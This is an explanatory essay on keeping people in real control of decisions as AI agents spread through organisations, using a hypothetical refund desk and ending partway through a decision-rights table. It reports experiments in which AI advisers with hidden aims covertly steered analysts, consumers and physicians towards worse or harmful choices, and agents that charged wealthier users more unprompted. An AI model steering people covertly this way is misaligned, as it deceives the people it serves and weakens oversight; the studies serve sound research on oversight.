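# Keeping people informed and in control of decisions as AI spreads through organisations

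## What it means for people in an organisation to control a decision

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system, judge its decisions and can change or stop them. Companies and public bodies rely on it where software now recommends or makes decisions that employees used to make themselves, such as those on job applications, benefit claims and credit. EU law requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Researchers had already spent decades on similar questions in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Today's AI systems are more opaque, and some are AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps and act through tools such as files, payments or messages.

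A hypothetical retailer's refund desk handles 10,000 requests a week. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. An AI agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and then either proposes a refund or pays it. According to her job description, the desk's manager still decides on refunds, and she is responsible if the desk pays fraudsters or turns away honest customers.

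That job description gives her formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision under a role, a policy or a law. Real authority is actual influence over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right. Economists have a mathematical model of how the two can diverge. The manager has all the formal authority at the desk, but her real authority depends on whether her judgment ever changes what happens to a refund.

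*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU watchdog, describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people make when influenced by a machine's recommendations.

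Frequent agreement with a tool is weak evidence on its own that an officer is approving its recommendations without checking them. An officer who studied every file would also agree with an accurate tool most of the time. Their decisions would differ only when the tool was wrong, and that difference can't be seen in a log of approvals.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* gives the usual names for the different ways people can oversee the agent. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. At the refund desk, the agent drafts "refund £40, damaged in transit", and no money moves until the manager or a clerk approves it.

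A person on the loop watches the system as it works and can intervene. Here the agent pays refunds by itself while someone follows the payments on a screen and can pause it. This works well for errors that stand out, such as a sudden run of large payments. It works badly for wrongful refusals, because a refused customer may shop elsewhere instead of complaining, and nothing unusual appears on the screen.

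A person in command sets the agent's aims and limits. She decides what it is for, caps the amounts it may pay, reviews the results every month and can withdraw it, but she may never see an individual request.

One desk can use all of these at once, for example by requiring approval for refunds above £200, monitoring smaller ones, and putting a head of operations in command of the whole. Gaube and colleagues draw a related distinction based on what the overseer acts on. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs, as when a clerk rejects an odd refund. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases, and leads to retraining or redesign. An analyst might notice, for example, that the agent refuses far more claims from one region, which the clerk could not discover by checking single requests, however carefully. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts.

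None of these positions guarantees control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) stress that a person can be in the loop and still lack the information or options to influence anything, for instance if their task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

### A manager who signs 400 refunds an hour

Suppose the retailer requires its manager to approve every refund request, and she signs 400 an hour. She has nine seconds for each and finishes the week's 10,000 requests in 25 hours. At two minutes each, they would take about 333 hours, the working week of eight or nine people, so a firm could easily end up allowing only nine seconds.

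In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects, and above all to the risk she is there to reduce. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default. Britain's exam regulator, Ofqual, came close to this in 2020. According to the EDPS, its external advisory group had no power to alter how it applied an algorithm for standardising school grades. About 40% of students received lower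 grades than their teachers had predicted.

The refund manager does better than that if her "reject" button really stops the payment, because she then has causal power over each request on her screen. If she has to write a three-minute explanation for each rejection, one rejection takes as long as handling twenty other requests. On the definitions of Sterz and colleagues, rejecting is still a real option, though an unattractive one, so she narrowly passes. This applies only to the requests that reach her. She has no power over refusals the agent sends without her signature, and if the agent misreads the returns policy, she can reject the results one at a time but cannot correct the reading.

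She mostly lacks epistemic access, which means "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". An overseer doesn't need perfect knowledge, but has to know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Nine seconds may be enough for a £6 phone case with a clear order record, but not for reading a customer's account of a faulty £900 laptop, opening the photographs and comparing both with the policy. A good track record for the agent makes the problem worse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other work. The manager also always sees the system's answer first, and Sterz and colleagues warn that a person who does so tends to notice the facts that fit it.

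Power and knowledge may be less separate in practice than in theory. In an experiment on oversight that involved a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. The finding concerns how people felt rather than what they knew, but it suggests that a manager who can't really say no may also stop feeling that she understands the requests.

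Self-control, in this account, means that a person can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it through, which requires a working mind and the ability to hold her attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot stay attentive. Refund requests arrive more often than vehicle emergencies, but reviewing them is nearly as monotonous. The manager probably has self-control at nine in the morning and has lost much of it by the third hour. The fault is in the design of the job, so telling her to concentrate won't fix it.

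Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to judge from outside. The manager must want to reduce the risks of the refund process while giving proper weight to the interests of customers and others. She may well want this, but if the retailer also measures her on the length of the queue, her two roles conflict. Sterz and colleagues list such role conflicts among the things that undermine an overseer's intentions. Accountability may make her more careful if she has to explain her decisions, but it may encourage her to approve if only rejections require a report. The EDPS describes another pressure, the fear of overruling a system that later turns out to have been right.

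Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this view, a manager who lacks knowledge of the request and can no longer concentrate is not morally responsible for the bad refund she signed, although she is responsible according to the retailer's organisation chart. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, because the structure makes people responsible without giving them the agency to prevent harm.

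### Control beyond the person at the desk

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the machine together with the people who design, deploy and use it, rather than just the individual overseer. They wrote about autonomous weapons, where "meaningful human control" was a widely supported principle but lacked a detailed theory, and they intended their account to apply to civilian systems such as self-driving cars too. They set out two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

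Tracking requires the system to be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The idea is adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if her belief would have changed had the facts been different. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background, since most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A refund agent could go wrong in the same way if it learned to treat claims with a photograph as honest. Its decisions might match the staff's for months, until it pays someone who sends in a picture of somebody else's broken kettle.

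The manager's speed doesn't affect whether the agent tracks the right reasons, but it does affect whether anyone can show that it does. A year of nine-second approvals is hardly evidence that the agent responds to broken kettles and not to photographs. The reasons can belong to the designers or to whoever wrote the returns policy, not only to the manager. They can also be bad reasons. An agent that faithfully carries out a retailer's wish to refuse valid claims is under human control in this sense, which is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient.

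Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the agent judges photographs poorly but assume that the retailer checks them, while the manager knows she will take the blame but believes the agent judges photographs well. Everyone is acting in good faith, but the condition fails because nobody has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern between programmers and military commanders and call it a responsibility gap.

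Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier decision, as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink. If the head of operations set the rate of 400 an hour knowing how it would affect the checks, responsibility for the bad refunds traces back to that decision more than to any signature.

People disagree about whether control requires a human decision close in time to each act. In the debate over weapons, Peter Asaro argued that control requires one for every attack. Mark Roorda argued that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures can keep sufficient control with nobody involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle but doubt that this works in practice, since requiring a commander to assess a complicated system doesn't make her able to. The case for a signature on every request is much weaker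 for refunds, where most mistakes cost a few pounds, than for weapons. If a head of operations actually knows the agent's weaknesses, limits what it may pay and accepts the blame, she could have more control than the manager who signs 400 requests.

### How far AI has spread in firms

Across the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025 (OECD, 2026). In 2025, 52.0% of large firms used AI, compared with 17.4% of small ones. The latest data for firms in the OECD's November 2026 outlook are still from 2025, according to *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026), but some national figures are newer. In Finland, already among the leaders, 55% of enterprises used AI in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial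 intelligence technologies in 2026* (Statistics Finland, 2026).

Estimates of AI use vary considerably with who answers and what counts as use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. A firm can evidently count as using AI without having handed much over to it.

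A Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized European companies addresses control more directly. *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that 90% of the companies say people take the decisions, 61% say AI helps them decide, and only 2% of decisions are fully automated. These figures are reassuring about formal authority, but they don't show whether people have real authority. The Durham police could also have said that their officers took the decisions, and the retailer could have said the same of its manager.

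The spread of AI also matters because tools begin to use each other's output. Suppose the retailer set up its approval step when the refund agent read only the customer's message and the order record. A year later it buys a tool that scores customers for fraud and a chatbot that summarises complaints, and connects both to the agent. The manager now signs proposals based on the fraud score and the chatbot's summary, and a refusal may lower the customer's next score. Gaube and colleagues count such interdependencies among the new difficulties of oversight, along with model drift, the change in a system's performance over time.

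AI Forum New Zealand advises organisations to define oversight for each system individually and to keep evaluating whether it works. That is sensible advice, but a firm could define oversight for every system and still miss the connections between them. Adoption figures don't measure how often firms revisit the boundaries they have set. Firms probably do so rarely, because they tend to review a tool when they buy it, and linking two tools that have both passed review looks like a job for the IT department.

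## How AI gains influence over decisions that people formally make

By the time the refund manager sees a request, the agent has already chosen which records to open, decided what the request is about, ranked the possible responses, filled one in and written a justification. Each step can change what happens to the customer, even though the manager's formal authority stays the same.

### Before the request reaches the manager

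The agent first selects the evidence. A customer who says a £900 laptop is faulty sends a long message, three photographs and a letter from a repair shop, which the agent condenses to two lines. Even if both lines are true, they may leave out the letter, and the manager then decides without it unless she opens the file, which she can't do in nine seconds. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people across 30 decision settings, in which a language model disproportionately offered considerations in favour of whatever the user already leaned towards.

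Next, the agent frames the question. A person reading the same file could answer "no" to both "Has this customer shown that the laptop was faulty?" and "Do we have grounds to refuse?", but the first "no" leads to a refusal and the second to a refund. AI agents are also sensitive to framing, especially when the person specifies the task loosely. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents estimated how an exposure affected the incidence of a disease, under framings that either fitted or opposed prior expectations. The conclusions of one model, GLM-5.2, differed by 88 percentage points between the two framings. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified the measurements taken after the exposure.

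Ranking matters because people rarely read to the bottom of a list. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) tested 13 agents on choices of flights, health insurance and graduate programmes, in 325,000 experiments. Without being told to, eight systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for others who made identical requests. Some continued even when the user asked for the cheapest option. The agents could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the task.

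An agent can rank cases as well as options. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's agent for sorting reported phishing emails and found that the agent's ordering of the emails contributed significantly to analysts' efficiency. On the refund desk, the same function would determine which customers' cases the manager sees at nine in the morning and which the manager sees three hours later, when less attentive.

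The default is whatever happens if the manager changes nothing. An agent that fills in "refund £40" sets the default and also gives her a number to start from. Psychologists call the influence of a first number anchoring, and experience doesn't seem to protect against it. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years in the job saw listings with manipulated prices and anchored on them as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their own professional judgment.

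Finally, the agent supplies reasons, which the manager can paste into the file as her own. AI systems are good at this. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. An argument can apparently impress people without changing their decision, although similar averages could also hide individual donations that shifted in opposite directions.

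### Why a sensible manager stops checking

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) sets out the economic model of how formal and real authority diverge. Aghion and Tirole had boards and executives or supervisors and workers in mind, but the model fits a manager with an AI agent quite well.

A superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows what any project is worth, and some are so bad that someone uninformed would rather do nothing than pick at random. The superior learns the projects' values with probability E, and reaching that probability takes effort g(E). The subordinate learns them with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his is worth a·B to her on average, where a, between 0 and 1, measures how closely he shares her aims.

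If she knows the facts, she picks her own favourite and gets B. If only he knows them, he proposes his favourite, and she accepts because a·B is better than nothing. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it is her best choice in that position. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B − g(E).

A little more effort makes her more likely to get B, but in some of those cases she would have got a·B anyway by accepting the subordinate's proposal. She raises her effort until its marginal cost equals B(1 − a·e). The subordinate has real authority whenever he knows the facts and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e.

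In this example, an AI agent replaces the subordinate, B = 1, a = 0.9, and effort costs E²/2, so its marginal cost is E. The table compares a mediocre agent with a very good one. In the third row, a is interpreted as the probability that both sides favour the same project.

| | Agent informed half the time (e = 0.5) | Agent informed 95% of the time (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the manager learns the facts (E) | 0.55 | 0.145 |
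| Agent's real authority, (1 − E)·e | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Chance that the agent's choice prevails where hers would have differed | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Manager's expected payoff | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The agent's real authority rises from 0.23 to 0.81, although its formal role hasn't changed. Only about a third of this rise comes directly from the agent's better knowledge. If the manager had kept up her old effort, the agent's real authority would have reached only 0.43. The rest comes from her checking less, which makes sense for her because she ends up better off. So a firm can't prevent this shift just by hiring conscientious managers.

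Aghion and Tirole also show that an overloaded superior, like the manager with 400 requests an hour, finds each case harder to check, learns less about it, and "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". Expertise probably has the opposite effect because it makes checking easier. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the output, so they finished less.

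One of Aghion and Tirole's two main reasons for delegating formal authority doesn't apply to AI agents. They argue that a subordinate works harder when his boss can no longer overrule him. Overruling software doesn't reduce its effort, so this argument gives a firm no reason to let an AI agent make the final decision.

They also assume that the superior knows how far her subordinate shares her aims (a). Suppose the manager believes that a is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. She still checks as little as before, the very good agent still has real authority of 0.81, and her payoff falls to 0.54. She would have done better with the mediocre agent that shared her aims. The model also assumes that she knows when she is uninformed, whereas a manager who has read a fluent summary may think she knows the facts when she doesn't.

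### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

To measure an AI agent's influence on a decision, a researcher has to vary what the agent favours while keeping everything else the same. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* in October 2026 with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Herdağdelen took part in its fellows programme. They tested a common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

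The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to roll it out to all farms or discontinue it. The board wanted to see a gain of about 3% to 4%. Each analyst had data on the farms and about an hour to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four analytical decisions they faced before the fifth, which was the recommendation itself. Each of the four had two defensible options. They could measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms by adjusting for their differences in level, or by using difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time. They could assess the full membership or only the enrolled farms, and they could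 weight farms by production or count each one equally.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip set which option an AI agent would lean towards, for each analyst and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent which side to take, but also to stay honest, not tamper with the data, and change its view if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts weren't told about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

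On the four analytical decisions, people sided with the agent 86% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 50%, because a coin toss is unrelated to anyone's own opinion. The flip rate expresses the same result as the share of people who choose option A when the agent favours A, minus the share who choose A when it favours B. Suppose the agent favours A in 50 decisions and B in another 50. If people follow it 86% of the time in both halves, they choose A in 43 of the first 50 and 7 of the second. The flip rate is then 86% minus 14%, or 72 percentage points, which is what Herdağdelen and colleagues report.

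The subtraction removes agreement that would have occurred anyway. Suppose 95% of people choose A when the agent favours it and 85% still choose A when the agent favours B. A log of the cases where the agent recommended A would show 95% agreement, which looks like blind obedience, but the flip rate is only 10 points. If nobody in the trial chose an option because the agent had recommended the other one, a flip rate of 72 means that the coin toss determined about 72% of the analytical decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent recommended.

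Timing seems to explain part of the agent's influence. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, according to KIberblick, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet for the agent to change. But among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, and disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did. Research experience did not reliably reduce the influence, and nor did self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家.

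The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points. If the agent's lean had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), so the trial did not establish a direct effect by the usual 5% standard. It also did not establish that the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate (23 points, p = 0.110).

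Even so, the earlier decisions affect the recommendation, because they affect the estimate it depends on. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst can therefore judge the final question independently and still reach an answer that was largely determined by coin flips half an hour earlier.

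The analysts' own accounts reveal almost none of this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI only partly reveals its influence. A well-argued note in the retailer's refund file is therefore poor evidence that the manager came up with the argument.

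Several features of the study make 86% unreliable as a general rate of deference. Herdağdelen and colleagues had told the agent to take sides, and they used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is supposed to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. A 72-point effect is hard to produce by choosing a convenient analysis, so the late registration matters more for the smaller effects.

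The trial also produced evidence in favour of working with the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. But IT之家 doesn't say whether people were randomly assigned to work with or without the agent. If they weren't, the two groups may have differed in skill or motivation from the start, and the comparison can't show how much of the gap the agent caused. A capable coding agent probably prevents many coding errors, but these figures are weak evidence of how many.

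### Advisers with a hidden aim

The agent in that trial argued honestly for options that were all defensible. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 14 September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested what happens when an adviser covertly promotes an option that is worse for the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment in detail.

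The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best and three designed to be inferior. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral. A second had hidden instructions that awarded it 100 points if the user ended up with a particular inferior option, 50 for the other inferior options and none for the best. A third had the same aim plus a set of established influence tactics.

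The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred an inferior option by roughly five to eight. For example, if 20% of people would otherwise have preferred one, multiplying those odds by five would move them from 1 to 4 to 5 to 4, or 56%. The measured shift was up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and up to 20 for emotional ones.

Adding the influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect, so an organisation that checks for manipulative language could still approve a misaligned adviser that uses none. User satisfaction wouldn't reveal much either. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants called the two misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Some participants did mention possible ulterior motives without being asked. The decisions were hypothetical, so the results reflect stated preferences, and people spending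 their own money might examine the advice more carefully.

Professional knowledge may protect people less than one would hope. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, gave 225 physicians anonymised cases from their own field, neurocritical care. When hidden instructions told the AI to steer them towards harmful choices, the physicians made harmful choices at 49% of the targeted decision points, compared with 2% when the same model steered them towards correct options. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Experts could in principle have caught these errors, but the study did not measure how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work.

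Suppliers are more likely to give an AI system a hidden commercial aim than to instruct a medical system to harm patients, and telling people about the commercial aim may not be enough. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling them that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

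### Options that the supplier's training leaves out

An AI supplier can influence its customers' decisions without hidden instructions or bad intentions. A language model produces the answers that its training has made likely, and its developers shape which answers are likely through the texts they train it on and the answers they reward afterwards. When someone asks for three options, the model lists three likely ones. It leaves out options that training has made unlikely, and the list doesn't show that they are missing.

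Suppose the supplier trained the refund agent mainly on records from retailers that either paid a refund or refused one. The manager also has the authority to offer repairs, replacement parts and partial refunds, but the agent hardly ever proposes them. She only approves or rejects its proposals, and after a year the retailer has in effect stopped offering repairs. Nobody at the retailer decided this, and probably nobody at the supplier did either. An update to the model could reverse the change with as little notice.

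Such leanings can be consistent. When Herdağdelen and colleagues gave the agent no side to argue for, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. An organisation that asked it for ten fresh analyses would mostly get the same judgment calls and might mistake that for confirmation. The same applies across organisations, which is why Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of a false consensus if many teams rely on one model. In a post on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises a similar worry, that AI's "distinctive analytical choices" could influence how people understand the economy and society.

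Models can also have more ordinary preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models and found that all had highly consistent preferences between entities. All five gave donation advice that followed those preferences without being instructed to. Their performance on tasks was mostly unaffected. On a question-answering test, any differences in favour of preferred entities were under one percentage point, and on complex agent tasks the researchers found none. A retailer that tests a new agent only for accuracy could therefore miss a consistent bias in the agent's advice.

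Stable leanings also have an advantage, because a manager who wants a particular answer may find it harder to get from an AI agent than from an eager subordinate. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents received prompts stating an anti-immigration belief before they analysed data on immigration. Their average estimates barely moved, whereas human researchers' estimates shifted towards their own attitudes. This result contrasts with the large framing effects found with GLM-5.2, but the experiments used different tasks and manipulations. A firm can't infer from either how its own tool will behave.

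### When it makes sense to defer

A manager could reply that she defers to the agent because it has more information than she does. Aghion and Tirole's model supports her, since in it an uninformed superior is right to accept a proposal from someone who mostly shares her aims. The evidence on accuracy supports her too. In Bono's trial, analysts who worked with the phishing agent reached verdicts that were 77% more accurate than a control group's, and they found up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute. Schwardmann found that AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them, because its information affected them more than the flattery did. Most of the experts whom Schwardmann surveyed beforehand had predicted otherwise.

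Deferring to an AI agent makes sense for questions that have a right answer. An email either is a phishing attempt or isn't, so a firm can later count how often the agent was correct. If the agent was correct more often than the staff, the firm has reason to trust its judgment over theirs, and a person who insists on her own view will make more mistakes.

That answer works much less well for choices that rest on priorities. Whether the cooperative should care about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost depends on whether its members are shorter of land or of money, and on what they want from the service. Weighting farms by production makes the large ones count for more. The agent can explain what follows from each choice, and may do it better than any analyst, but knowing more about statistics gives it no better claim to decide how much each farm should count. Other judgment calls rest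 on facts. The right comparison method, for example, depends on how the enrolled farms would have developed without advice, which the data may be unable to settle.

Even so, the analysts in the trial have a reasonable defence. They didn't know that a coin flip had decided the agent's side, both options were respectable, and accepting a suggestion saved time. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The difference matters little to the cooperative's board, which asked for an expert's judgment about its farms. Four coin flips mostly determined the answer it got, even though that answer was well explained.

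Many everyday decisions mix facts and priorities. Suppose the refund agent estimates a 30% chance that a claim is fraudulent. If the retailer thinks paying a fraudster is as bad as refusing an honest customer, it should pay, because the customer is probably honest. If it thinks paying a fraudster is three times as bad, it should refuse, since 0.3 times 3 is more than 0.7. The manager has good reason to accept the 30% estimate from an agent with a proven record. But how much worse one mistake is than the other depends on how the retailer wants to treat its customers, and an agent that displays only "refuse" has made that decision for her.

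## Deciding which decisions people keep and which AI may take

A firm that uses an AI agent has to set a control boundary, the line between decisions the agent may take alone and those that need a person. Engineers faced the same problem long before language models, and their early solution was a scale of automation levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea equipment.

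### Scales of autonomy

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, grade automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. On this model, the refund agent has a level for each function rather than one overall. It gathers and analyses information without help, proposes a decision, and can't pay until the manager approves. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, the manager now reads summaries of claims instead of the claims themselves.

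In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, like a clerk who handles a claim herself and asks the agent for the order history. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any part of it. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads and asks for her knowledge and preferences. She can request changes but may have no way to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important action. An observer can read the logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

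Feng and colleagues treat an AI agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A retailer can make a very capable agent ask before every payment while letting a less capable one sort emails unattended. So a firm that installs a better model still has to decide how much the agent may do on its own.

Giving a whole system a single level of autonomy makes it hard to see who decides what. Feng and colleagues illustrate the approver level with an agent that writes a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent decides which datasets to download and analyse without consulting the user, and later asks the user to confirm that the report will be a casual document with bullet points. In the trial with the farming cooperative, analytical choices like the agent's selection of datasets did much to determine the final recommendation.

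An agent's level of autonomy can also be a poor guide to its risk. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, distinguish authority, meaning which decisions an agent may take, from autonomy, meaning how independently it takes them in practice. They point out that firms already delegate authority when they let an agent interpret and prioritise information, before any planning takes place. They tested their autonomy score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs, with companies further from the customer doing better with more autonomous agents and companies nearer the customer doing worse. One simulated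 game can't show where real supply chains should use autonomous agents, but in this one no single level of autonomy would have suited every company.

Setting the boundary decision by decision makes more sense. At the refund desk, someone decides which documents count as evidence, how to read the returns policy, whether a claim meets it and whether to pay. The retailer could give the agent any of these decisions and leave the others to people.

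### What should move the boundary

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of a task that someone might delegate. Five bear most directly on which decisions people keep and which AI may take.

Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences would be if it went wrong. A £900 laptop is more critical than a £6 phone case. Uncertainty is ambiguity about the situation, the inputs or the chance of success. A crack in a photograph, for example, could be transit damage or ordinary wear. Verifiability is how easy and cheap it is to check the result. Checking whether an order number exists takes seconds, but it may never be possible to establish whether the customer dropped the kettle. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference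 rather than fact, and Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo.

There is more reason to involve a person when a decision is critical or subjective, and more reason to let the AI proceed when the decision is easy to check or reverse. Uncertainty is less straightforward, because a person may not handle it better than an AI. The manager can help with the cracked laptop if she can phone the customer or the courier, but if she has only the same photograph as the AI, she has to guess too.

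Firms can easily overestimate how reversible a decision is. The retailer can correct a wrongful refusal by paying later, but only if somebody notices it, so a reversible decision that nobody checks is often permanent in practice. A firm can also sometimes make a decision easier to reverse instead of giving it to a person, for example by holding payments for a day. Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish drafting an email, which is easy to undo, from sending it.

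They also propose that when a task's result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the task should be divided until someone can verify the result of each part. For example, "handle this claim" is hard to check as a whole, but it includes easily checked questions such as "did the courier record any damage?" Dividing the task will still leave questions of priority, such as whether to make an exception for a loyal customer whose warranty ran out last week.

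### The AI Decision Matrix

A scheme with eleven characteristics is too unwieldy for most managers. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses only two, ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how much doubt the data leave about the answer. Risk is how bad a wrong decision would be, including how hard it would be to reverse. The briefing draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and takes its examples from One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications firm that was running more than 50 AI agents in early 2026.

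| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts, and a person who owns the process watches for patterns | Grouping customers for marketing campaigns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Leaders set limits, AI acts within them, and people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
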